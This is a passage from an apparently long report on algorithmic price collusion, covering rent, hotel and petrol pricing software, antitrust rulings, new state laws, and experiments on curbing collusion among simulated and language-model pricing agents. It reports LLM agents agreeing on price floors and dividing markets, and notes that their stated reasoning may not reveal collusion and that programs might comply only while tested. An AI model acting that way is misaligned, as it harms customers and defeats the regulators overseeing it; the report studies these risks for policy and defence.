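where *p* is the rent, *c* the marginal cost and ε the percentage of tenants lost. For a building on its own, ε is 4.79 and the rent is 1.26 times the cost. If a quarter of flats use the software, ε falls to about 4.08 and the rent rises to 1.33 times the cost. That is an increase of about 5 per cent, or some $70 on a rent of $1,500. The calculation would give a positive overcharge for any market in which landlords used the software, whatever they did with it. It is therefore not independent support for the finding of coordination, and the $25 estimate, which at least comes with a test, deserves more weight.

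The effect may be as small as $25 because apartment buildings are usually almost full, a point made in a PYMNTS article that draws on a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. If one landlord raises the rent, its neighbour has few empty flats for the tenants who leave, so the two buildings were already taking few tenants from each other and would gain little by coordinating. Nobody seems to have tested the model's explanation on rents.

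Bans on the software could provide a better test. Seattle passed one in June 2025, with a fine of $7,500 for each violation, and New York and California later became the first states to do so, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). No study yet seems to compare rents before and after a ban with those in similar cities that had none. A column in the Washington Examiner, *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), blames the bans for one-year rent increases of 7.3 per cent in New York City and 16.9 per cent in San Francisco. But cities are most likely to ban the software when rents are already rising, and New York and San Francisco both have a severe shortage of homes.

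### How closely the markets resemble the simulations

The German petrol result comes closest to the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. As far as anyone knows, nobody told the programs to keep prices high. Margins rose only when all the local stations had adopted pricing software, the increase took time, and stations began responding faster to price cuts. The Amazon cycle resembles some of Klein's simulations, in which the same program always made the costly move of raising the price again, but on Amazon a person wrote that move into the rule. The initial fall in Amazon prices has no parallel in the founding simulations. The rental result is closer to Cao and Hu's theory of sellers who take advice from the same source, because the apparent coordination occurred only among users of the same company's software.

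Even for petrol, the resemblance could be superficial. Nobody outside the software companies knows how these programs learn, and a2i's published description doesn't mention deliberately experimenting with prices, which Q-learning requires. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, but the simulated programs needed 850,000 rounds. The two are comparable only if the software treats every minute or so as a new round, even when it leaves the price unchanged. Training on past data could shorten the process, and Clark and Ershov report that petrol software starts this way. But those data mostly record how people set prices, and what the simulated programs learned in training carried over poorly to new rivals.

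## What antitrust law can reach when software sets prices

If the pricing programs of two neighbouring petrol stations stop undercutting each other, drivers pay more but may have no legal remedy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, while Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of cooperation. Neither rule prohibits high prices alone, or prices that merely rise together. Whether the law applies therefore depends on what a court will accept as proof that the sellers coordinated.

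### What counts as an agreement

An agreement need not be written or even spoken. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, describes it in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The court lets plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence, since outsiders rarely find a record of the deal. They must show parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together, and "plus factors" that point to coordination. The court names three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances.

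The Third Circuit accepts that in a market with few sellers, the first two factors may prove very little, since a seller may choose not to cut its price simply because its rivals would match the cut.

Judges and economists use the word "tacit" differently. To judges, a tacit agreement is a real agreement that nobody put into words, and it is illegal. What economists call tacit collusion is closer to what judges call conscious parallelism. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit restated the settled rule that conscious parallelism does not violate Section 1, even when each firm acts after watching what its competitors do.

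European law similarly lets firms adapt intelligently to what their rivals do but forbids them to knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. A firm can break this rule by staying silent. In 2009 the administrator of E-TURAS, an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared, sent the agencies a message about capping discounts at 3 per cent and then built the cap into the system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that national courts could presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined in, unless it had publicly distanced itself or offered other evidence to the contrary. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it.

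### Software that carries out a human agreement

Antitrust law applies most easily when people agree on prices and use software to keep to the agreement. Trod and GB eye, two British companies, sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK site. In 2011 they agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing software accordingly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British enforcer, fined Trod £163,371 in 2016. GB eye, which had reported the cartel, paid no fine. In a related American case, David Topkins, an executive of another poster seller, pleaded guilty in 2015 to fixing prices using code he had written.

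These cases needed no new law. The companies had talked, and one of them informed on the other, so the CMA had evidence from a participant, as the FBI did in the lysine case. The software only automated the work of checking a rival's price on every product. If the two sellers had independently chosen rules that never undercut each other, customers would have paid the same prices, but the CMA would have had a much harder case.

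### Hotels that buy the same software

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a common third party (the hub), such as a software vendor. American courts also require a rim, an agreement that connects the rivals to each other. Without that agreement, the rivals have only separate contracts with the same supplier. Two appeal courts have considered whether hotels that used the same company's pricing software had such an agreement.

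In the first case, guests sued Cendyn, a software company, and the owners of casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, recommends a price for each room at least once a day, and the company advertised that hotels accept 90 per cent of its recommendations. The hotels began using the software at different times between 2004 and 2014.

The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software and follow its prices, and that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised room prices. The district judge found too little to support the first claim, and the guests dropped it during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and other western states, rejected the second in August 2025 because a licence obliges Cendyn to supply software and the hotel to pay for it, but does not restrict what the hotel can charge. The court compared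 Cendyn to a research firm that sells the same study of customers' tastes to several hotels. Each hotel might charge more after reading the study, but it has as much reason as before to undercut the others.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because pricing software recommends a price and a study of customers' tastes doesn't. Software that advises most of the sellers in a market could also account for how its other clients will respond. In Cao and Hu's model, two sellers who follow the same adviser can end up with high prices even though each would gain by ignoring it. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court decided the case on that basis.

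The Ninth Circuit's ruling on shared pricing software is narrower than the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* suggests. The AAI objects that the ruling exempts such software from the rule of reason, the test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But in footnotes, the court says that its analysis might change if a vendor shared confidential information among its clients, and that hotels that agreed to follow even non-binding recommendations could still be liable. It also leaves open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding authority over its prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

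The second case concerned casino-hotels in Atlantic City that used the same software. Here the guests did allege that the hotels supplied current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, that the program used each hotel's data in its advice to the others, and that the hotels knew this. The recommended prices went straight into each hotel's booking system. Only staff with special permission could override them, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so. A former executive of the vendor had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

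The district judge dismissed this claim too, partly because the guests had not explained how the algorithm pooled the data. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026. It held that guests cannot describe how proprietary software works internally before the court has given them access to the evidence. It also held that the hotels' adoption of the software over 14 years did not matter, because the alleged conspiracy was their joint use of it from 2018, not their purchase of it.

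### Where the two courts differ

| | Las Vegas, Ninth Circuit | Atlantic City, Third Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed with each other through the vendor |
| Pooling of confidential data | No allegation | Central allegation |
| Hotels accept 90% of recommendations | They may trust the advice or find it convenient | Supports an inference of agreement |
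| Hotels can override the price | The licence leaves them free to compete | No defence if they agreed to follow it |
| Higher prices, emptier rooms | Consistent with seeking profit | Against a hotel's interest unless its rivals do the same |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The two rulings are legally consistent. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another, because the guests had given up that claim. The Third Circuit ruled almost entirely on that question, and it mentions the Ninth Circuit's ruling only in a footnote on the history of the Las Vegas case. Lawyers still read the rulings differently. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the second as a break from the first. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, call it a potential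 conflict that might lead to Supreme Court review. Holland & Knight (2026) offer the reading that best fits both opinions. They see an emerging consensus that a claim can go forward if the plaintiffs allege that the vendor pooled rivals' confidential data, and otherwise fails.

The courts disagree about what some of the facts suggest. In both cases the guests complained that casino-hotels had stopped filling rooms at low prices and begun charging fewer guests more. The Ninth Circuit saw nothing suspicious in this, since a firm is supposed to maximise profit. The Third Circuit reasoned that an empty room costs a casino-hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel, because the casino-hotel also loses what the guest would have spent gambling. A casino-hotel with falling occupancy should therefore cut its prices, unless it knows that its rivals will not. The court wrote that, apart from collusion,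 "we can think of no other explanation".

There is at least one. Suppose a room costs *c* to provide, each guest brings in a gambling profit of *g*, and a 1 per cent price rise loses the hotel ε per cent of its guests. If ε is constant, the most profitable price for a hotel acting alone is

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}\,(c-g)$$

If ε is 4 and *c* is $60, a hotel that makes a gambling profit of $30 per guest should charge $40 for a room. If that profit falls to $15, the hotel should charge $60 and accept more empty rooms, whatever its rivals do. The court's figures are consistent with such a change, since gambling's share of the Atlantic City industry's revenue fell from about 72 per cent in 2017 to about 55 per cent in 2019. But higher room prices would explain part of that fall, so the figures are far from proof that gambling became less profitable.

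The price data are also less striking after adjusting for inflation. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. American consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent over those years, so the real increase was closer to 10 per cent.

The Third Circuit could still have been right to let the case continue, because at this stage a judge must assume that the complaint's factual claims are true and ask only whether they make an agreement plausible. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) points out that the ruling does not hold that the software is unlawful or settle how it worked. If the evidence shows that Cendyn never used one hotel's data to advise another, the case will be much more like the Las Vegas case. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit*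 (2026) adds that several district courts had already dismissed claims about pricing software, so the decision matters even if the hotels eventually win.

### The RealPage settlement

The federal case against RealPage ended without a ruling on whether the company broke the law. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports that a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. Under the settlement, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages, but it has to change its software.

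The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes the data the software uses when it recommends a rent from the data used to train its models. The software may no longer use confidential data from other owners' buildings when it recommends a rent. The one exception is for buildings with too little history of their own, for which it may use data from outside their metropolitan area for up to two years.

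RealPage may train its models on other owners' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. Data on what other owners actually charge may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. No model may capture geographic effects below the state level. Under these limits, a landlord can learn little from the models about nearby buildings.

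Other terms make it easier for a landlord to charge less than the software suggests. RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation or reward its staff for getting landlords to accept recommendations. If the software limits how far a rent can move in a day, the limit must be the same in both directions, so that rents can fall as quickly as they rise. The software may automatically accept its own recommendations only within limits the landlord has set. RealPage also may not discuss pricing strategies or market trends based on confidential data at its user meetings.

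A court-appointed monitor can inspect the code and training records for three years, and the Justice Department can extend that period by up to 18 months. If the department decides within five years that the terms have not fixed the problem, it can ask the court for more terms. These powers seem more useful than a fine would have been, because they let an outsider check how the software sets prices.

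The main criticism of the settlement is that it still lets the software use public data, such as advertised rents. Common Dreams quotes one critic as saying that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" That is legally true only if the landlords have agreed to something, but the criticism makes good economic sense. The settlement doesn't limit how many neighbouring landlords may follow the software's recommendations. A ban on sharing nonpublic data would have changed nothing at the German petrol stations, because their prices were already public.

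The Justice Department received eight public comments on the settlement and kept its terms, according to its response in *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2026). It has also pursued the landlords. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that one of them, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. The department's July *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) covers another settlement, with the property manager Willow Bridge.

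The department's account of what makes shared software illegal is broader than the settlement terms. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes the position the department took in its brief in the Las Vegas case and, with the FTC, in earlier filings. In the department's view, a common algorithm can violate Section 1 even if it supplies only starting prices and the sellers end up charging different amounts. Rivals can also form an agreement without any contact between them if a vendor proposes a joint plan and they accept by signing up. The brief dates from the Biden administration, but the department kept the same general view after the change of government. When it announced the RealPage terms, Gail Slater, then head of its antitrust division, said that "RealPage was replacing competition with coordination" (Fortune, 2025), a claim no court tested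 at trial.

### Programs that learn high prices independently

No competition authority appears to have won a case against firms whose separate programs learned on their own to keep prices high. The poster sellers had agreed with each other, and the hotels and landlords shared a vendor. Without either, there may be no proposal that anyone made or accepted.

If drivers sued two petrol stations like those in Assad and colleagues' study under American antitrust law, they could show parallel conduct, because margins rose after both stations adopted software. They could also show a motive, though any two neighbouring stations have one. Their best argument might be that a station that adopted the software alone gained nothing measurable, so buying it made sense only if the station expected its neighbour to buy it too. The station could answer that it had hoped to save labour or forecast demand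 better. Even if it did expect its neighbour to follow, that expectation would not amount to an agreement. The claim would probably fail unless the drivers found a message between the stations or showed that a vendor had promised each of them the other's cooperation.

Language models that email each other would give the drivers a stronger case. When three vending agents agreed to sell no drink below $2.15, they left a written record like an ordinary cartel's. It is less clear whether a firm is responsible for a promise that its program made without its knowledge. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. American courts do not seem to have decided the point. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, suggested asking whether "a guy named Bob" could lawfully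 collect every firm's secret pricing plans and tell them all what to charge. If he could not, an algorithm probably shouldn't do it either. The Third Circuit quotes this rule of thumb with approval.

The test works well for a vendor like RealPage and for agents that bargain with each other. From the customers' point of view, it gives the wrong result for programs that only watch public prices. A man called Bob who runs a petrol station may lawfully see his neighbour's price and decide not to undercut it, so the test allows a program to do the same.

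Some enforcers have powers that don't depend on an agreement. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition". It used this power against four makers of petrol additives whose pricing practices were similar but independent, but an appeals court overturned its order in 1984 because the companies had ordinary business reasons for those practices. Britain's CMA can go further by investigating a whole market and ordering changes if it finds that competition works badly, even if no firm has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor found coordination in the cement industry and ordered the largest producer to sell a plant, without having to prove a cartel. A 2021 CMA review listed collusion between autonomous algorithms as a possible harm. The CMA could in principle use its market investigation power against such collusion, though the remedy would be an order about future conduct, not a fine.

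### New laws in California and New York

Two American states have changed the rules for pricing software. Governor Newsom signed California's AB 325 on 6 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition doesn't require the data to be confidential.

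The Act prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations. This second prohibition extends the law because it requires no agreement between competitors. A vendor that cut off clients who overrode its recommended prices might violate it.

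AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under the state's antitrust law. A complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would help plaintiffs like the hotel guests, who can see the prices but not the software. It wouldn't help drivers who buy from petrol stations that run separate programs, because those programs are not common algorithms and no coercion is involved.

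New York's law is narrower, covering only residential rents, but much stricter. Governor Hochul signed it on 16 October 2025 and it took effect on 15 December. Software performs what the law calls a coordinating function if it collects data on rents, supply or leases from two or more owners, analyses the data, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such software breaks the law, and nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with each other. The law makes no exception for public data, so it covers much of what the RealPage settlement does not.

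RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the New York law. It argues that a recommended rent based on lawful information is speech protected by the First Amendment. The argument is stronger against this law than in an ordinary price-fixing case, because courts have long allowed governments to punish agreements even when people make them by talking. There is less precedent for a law that prohibits acting on advice whether or not anyone agreed to follow it. New York can reply that it is regulating how landlords set rents, and that the advice itself remains legal to publish.

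Both states' laws also leave out the case best known from the simulations. A landlord whose own program learned from its results and from advertised rents, without a shared vendor, would probably comply with both laws even if the program had learned to punish rivals' price cuts.

### Whether to prohibit the algorithm itself

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms directly. He argues that prices stay high because each seller plans to reward high prices and punish low ones. Courts can't examine a plan in someone's head, so the law requires an agreement and prohibits the communication that usually produces such plans. But when software sets prices, the plan is in the program, and a court could read the code or test how the program responds to a rival's price cut. Harrington would make it illegal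 to use a program with such a plan, regardless of how the seller came to have it.

He recognised that a careless prohibition would also ban efficient software, so he wanted to prohibit only the properties that programs tend to have when they collude and lack when they compete. This aim is sensible but may be difficult to meet, because responding to a rival's price is a normal part of competition.

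The earlier example of two shops shows the difficulty. When a shop charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, it sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, and it maximizes its immediate profit by answering a rival's cut of 1 with a cut of 0.25. An investigator might reasonably call a program's cut of 0.45 a punishment, because it is larger than immediate profit justifies. But if customers compared prices more carefully, so that the shop sold 12 − 2*p* + 1.8*r* units, 0.45 would be the most profitable immediate response. The same code would be a threat in one market and ordinary competition in the other, and nobody could tell which without estimating demand.

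Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, made a related objection in 1962, when people still set prices. He argued that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it chooses a price, because no rational firm could obey. The same objection applies when a program sets the price. If sellers feared liability for matching price cuts, some would match fewer of them, and their customers would pay more. Sellers might also give up software that helps customers, such as the rent programs that made flats cheaper during the last recession. Better forecasting can also make collusion harder. The Third Circuit cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasting increases a firm's temptation to undercut its rivals when customers are likely to pay high prices.

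Supporters of a prohibition can answer part of this. Code is better evidence of why a price changed than a manager's memory, and an enforcer could pursue only extreme cases, such as a program that responds to a small price cut with a long price war. The reset rule on Amazon would also be easy to recognise. But a prohibition that covered only the punishment of price cuts would miss the pricing lottery and the other theoretical cases in which prices rise without punishment.

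Language models weaken the strongest part of the proposal. A seller may instruct the model only to maximise long-run profit, and the rest of the strategy is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Investigators would have to rely on experiments, and the GPT-4 agents would probably have been legal under a ban on punishing rivals for price cuts, because they barely reacted to such cuts.

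## Tests of measures against algorithmic collusion

Antitrust law does little to restrain programs that independently learn to charge high prices, so it matters whether other measures can lower them. Researchers have tested several, mostly on simulated sellers. The easiest is to tell the model not to collude.

### Instructions not to collude

Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion to the prompts of their GPT-5-mini agents, without explaining how to follow it. Two patient agents charged 2.31 without the instruction and 1.04 with it, which is barely above the unit cost of 1 and 29 per cent below the competitive price. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few owners would keep the instruction for long. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to include it and that an authority may be unable to check whether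 they have. Each condition had only five runs.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a milder text, which warned that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. The sellers were two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 in the usual two-seller logit market, using the two prompts written by Fish and colleagues. Garra tested two other measures in the same way, with seven runs for each combination.

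| Measure | Price with the profit-focused prompt | Price with the prompt that mentions undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty on overcharges | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With the profit-focused prompt, the warning lowered the price from 57 per cent to 24 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the other prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, and they rose slightly after the warning. Garra calls the estimates exploratory, and chance could account for some of these differences.

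*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer prohibition in the market of Lin and colleagues, where two firms can avoid competing by each giving up one of two products. The notice banned firms from dividing the market in this way, restricting output, or coordinating with competitors. It barely reduced market division, with the average score falling from 3.10 to 3.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, though this may be chance, as there were 15 runs with the notice and 15 without.

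GPT-5 Mini is also the model that followed Keppo and colleagues' instruction too well, so the choice of model can't explain the difference, but the task may. A pricing agent can avoid colluding simply by charging less, whereas a firm that wants to avoid specialising has to make more of the product that costs it more to produce, and the same notice included an instruction to maximise its own profit.

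### Penalties from outside

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that a prohibition without a penalty leaves collusion as profitable as before. They set out what a penalty must achieve:

$$p\,S \;\ge\; \pi^{C}-\pi^{N}$$

Here *p* is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the firm, and the right-hand side is the extra profit from collusion. If a prohibition carries no sanction, *S* is zero.

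They therefore built an enforcement system outside the models. A program monitors how much each firm makes of each product and issues a warning if the firms appear to have divided the market. If they continue, it fines them 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and as a last resort it suspends them. A firm that spreads its production across products again can recover its good standing.

In this market, a full division of the products raises each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 a round. A 35 per cent fine takes 630 of the 1,800, so it outweighs the gain of 356 if it is imposed in at least 57 per cent of rounds. A 100 per cent fine outweighs the gain if it is imposed in at least one round in five.

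The researchers paired each of three models with itself and with each of the others, for 90 runs in total under each set of rules.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market division (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Change in total profit | – | −4% | −16% |

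With the costs in the published prompt, a competing firm makes 1.75 times as much of its cheaper product as of the other. A run counts as severe if, for example, that ratio exceeds about five for a firm. Enforcement reduced the average score for all six pairings. It involved 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The experiment does not show that the fines caused the difference, because each firm under the enforcement system also received a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to diversify. These repeated, specific reminders might have worked without fines, but no group of runs tested this.

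The scale is also a poor measure of harm to customers. Suppose each firm made 30 units of each product. Customers would pay the monopoly price of 70, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. But the score would be 0, because neither firm would have specialised. One of the system's four warning signals, which responds when firms' outputs stay very similar, might detect this. The fall in profit doesn't show whether customers were better off either, because part of that fall is the fines.

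Garra's hidden penalty is a cleaner test of whether money alone can change an agent's behaviour. Garra subtracted an expected penalty from the profit figure each agent saw, without telling the agents why. The penalty was the chance of detection, which rose when prices stayed high, multiplied by a running total of the seller's recent overcharges. With the profit-focused prompt, the price fell to 1.51, which is 8 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The agents' plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

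This penalty was much too weak to make all collusion unprofitable. By Garra's formula, if two sellers stayed at the monopoly price, their profit per 100 potential customers would drop from 33.8 to 17.4, less than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. But if they settled at a price of about 1.65, they would keep 26.9 after the penalty. The agents didn't find that price, though more capable ones might.

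The formula also uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority could only estimate.

### Changing the market

Garra's third seller picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 every round. The two agents ended up charging less than the competitive price in all 14 runs. Adding a seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.39 regardless of collusion, but with the profit-focused prompt the agents' price fell by 0.40, about five times as much. In Lee's experiments, mixing models from different providers did not by itself reduce collusion.

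A government could in principle run such a seller. At the prices the agents reached, the seller would serve about a fifth of the customers at a margin of roughly 0.47, which might or might not cover its fixed costs. Running it would be a much larger undertaking than issuing a warning. Garra also notes that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target.

An online marketplace can change the market more easily by choosing which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) showed that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering customers towards lower-priced sellers, according to Keppo and colleagues. The patience condition can be used to estimate roughly how much a simple version of this steering would destabilise collusion.

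If a platform displays only the cheapest seller and chooses at random when prices are equal, a seller that undercuts by a cent gets every customer, as in the textbook market with identical products. The discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price then rises from 0.39 to 0.50 for two sellers, and from 0.56 to 0.75 for four. Sellers as patient as the agents in most of these experiments, which have a discount factor of 0.95, could still collude. Customers would also lose the choice between products.

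The rule would be stronger if the platform rewarded a price cut for longer. In the vending-machine games, the seller that undercut the agreed floor lost its advantage as soon as a rival matched its price. If a platform with two sellers guaranteed all the customers for 14 rounds to the first seller to cut its price, undercutting would pay even with a discount factor of 0.95. The drawback is that the rival could not win those customers back during those rounds by charging even less.

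Platforms may not want fully competitive prices either. In the two-seller market, a platform that takes a fixed percentage of sales earns the most when both sellers charge about 1.73, which is below the monopoly price of 1.93 but well above the competitive price of 1.47.

### Auditing a seller's prices

An authority could also look for signs of collusion in the records that pricing software leaves. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), a study of nine models, found that reading the models' stated reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test of prices and sales instead. They doubt that inspecting code would reveal much about a neural network, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a program might comply only while it is being tested.

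Their test measures what they call calibrated regret, the same thing as swap regret in the theory of learning programs. For a seller that charged price *pₜ* in round *t*, it is

$$R(c)=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

In this formula *c* is the seller's unit cost and *xₜ*(*p*) is how much it would have sold at price *p* in that round, given its rivals' actual prices. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, and *R* is the extra profit per round from the best set of replacements. *R* should be almost zero for a competing seller, whereas a colluding seller could profit by undercutting. The seller passes if *R* is close to zero for at least one cost that the regulator considers plausible.

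An auditor can't observe sales at prices the seller didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the software choose prices partly at random and record the probability of each. Suppose it charges 8 in nine rounds out of ten and 7 in the other, when it sells 50 units. To estimate average sales at 7, the auditor divides 50 by the 0.1 probability of charging that price to get 500, counts the other nine rounds as zero, and averages over all ten to get 50. The estimate is noisy for prices the software rarely charges, so the audit needs many rounds.

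The original version required the seller to give every possible price some chance of being charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement, since a shop may have good reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the demand that makes the seller look worst while still fitting the data. A program that kept one high price and never tested a lower one would therefore probably fail. This might do some good in itself, because many simulated programs kept their prices high only after they had stopped experimenting.

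Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that two kinds of high pricing would pass the audit. In one, a seller prices as though its costs were higher than they are. In the two-seller market, where the true cost is 1, a seller at the monopoly price could earn about 22 per cent more in a single round by undercutting its rival, so it should fail. But if its cost were 1.53, the monopoly price would be its best reply to a rival charging the same. A regulator that thought 1.53 plausible would have to pass both sellers. In the refined study's simulations, Q-learning programs with high prices failed the audit if the regulator knew their costs precisely, but passed if it allowed for costs far above the true ones.

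A seller could also pass the audit by ignoring information that would lead it to charge less. Suppose a hotel knows which nights will be quiet but charges 150 every night. If 150 is the best single price on average, the hotel passes, although it could earn more by charging less on quiet nights.

The higher prices that result from unequal speeds would probably pass an audit as well. In the earlier example, the fast shop always charges its best reply, so it has no regret. The slow shop, which charges 4.29, could raise its profit by less than half a per cent if the fast shop's price stayed fixed, and so small a gain would be hard for an audit to detect.

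### Who would have to act

| Measure | Who must act | Data needed | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or warning in the prompt | Each seller | Access to the prompt, to check that it is there | Simulated markets with language models |
| Monitoring and fines | An authority with power to fine | Each firm's output of each product, and an estimate of competitive output | Simulated markets with language models |
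| Penalty on overcharges | An authority with power to fine | Prices, sales, and the competitive and monopoly prices | Simulated markets with language models |
| Additional seller | A government or a new firm | Costs and a rough competitive price | Simulated markets with language models |
| Showing customers cheaper sellers | The platform | Prices on the platform | Models of markets with learning programs |
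| Regret audit | A regulator, with records kept by the seller | Price, sales and price probabilities in every round, and a range of plausible costs | Simulated Q-learning sellers |

The closest thing to a field test of audits is a related test of competitive behaviour, cited by Hartline and colleagues, that Chassang and co-authors applied to real bids in procurement auctions. That test requires every firm's bidding history, whereas the regret audit requires only one seller's records. Its use on real bids is encouraging, but it does not establish that pricing software would produce usable records in an ordinary market.

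The instruction is the easiest measure to introduce but the least dependable, because it relies on the seller to include it, and the seller profits from leaving it out. Fines for high prices alone would usually need new law, because American antitrust law does not prohibit high prices in themselves, and European Union law does so only when a dominant firm's prices are unfairly high. Requiring every seller to pass an audit would also need a legal basis. A marketplace could change its display rules without legislation, and it could measure the effect on real prices by changing them in only some product categories.

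## Harms that competition does not prevent

Competition protects customers who can see what they are getting and can buy elsewhere, but it does nothing for people who live downwind of a factory and buy nothing from it. If one producer pays for a pollution filter and its rivals do not, it has to charge more and loses sales to them, so competition pushes every producer to leave the filter out. Societies usually deal with this kind of harm through liability, which makes a firm pay for the damage afterwards, or through regulation, which makes every firm install the filter.

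### Two firms that would both rather be safe

In the earlier example of two shops, a shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, and supply costs nothing. Suppose now that making the product safe costs 1 per unit. Each firm decides whether to pay for safety, and then both set their prices. A firm's best price is

$$p = 3 + \frac{r}{4} + \frac{c}{2}$$

where *c* is 1 if the firm pays for safety and 0 if it doesn't. Each firm that cuts safety also creates a risk of an accident. The expected cost of that risk is 5 to each of the two firms, because an accident at one damages trust in both, and 20 to people who buy from neither.

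| | Prices | Profit before accidents | Profit after accidents | Expected cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 4.67 | 26.9 each | 26.9 each | 0 |
| One cuts safety | 4.13 (cutter), 4.53 | 34.2 (cutter), 25.0 | 29.2 (cutter), 20.0 | 20 |
| Both cut safety | 4.00 | 32.0 each | 22.0 each | 40 |

A firm earns at least 2 more by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut, and each earns 22.0 instead of 26.9. Their customers gain about 10 in total from the lower prices, but outsiders lose 40.

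The result depends on how much of the damage falls on the firms. If each firm that cut safety did less than about 2.6 in damage to each of the two firms, both would be happy to race and only outsiders would want them to stop. If that damage were more than about 7.3, neither firm would cut safety.

Liability works well here if the firms can pay. Making a firm pay even an eighth of the harm it does to outsiders would cost it 2.5, slightly more than it gains by cutting. But suppose the expected cost of 20 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs outsiders 2,000. The threat of a lawsuit would then deter the firm only if it expected to have at least 228 left to pay with after the disaster. Preventing accidents that would bankrupt the company therefore has to depend mainly on regulation.

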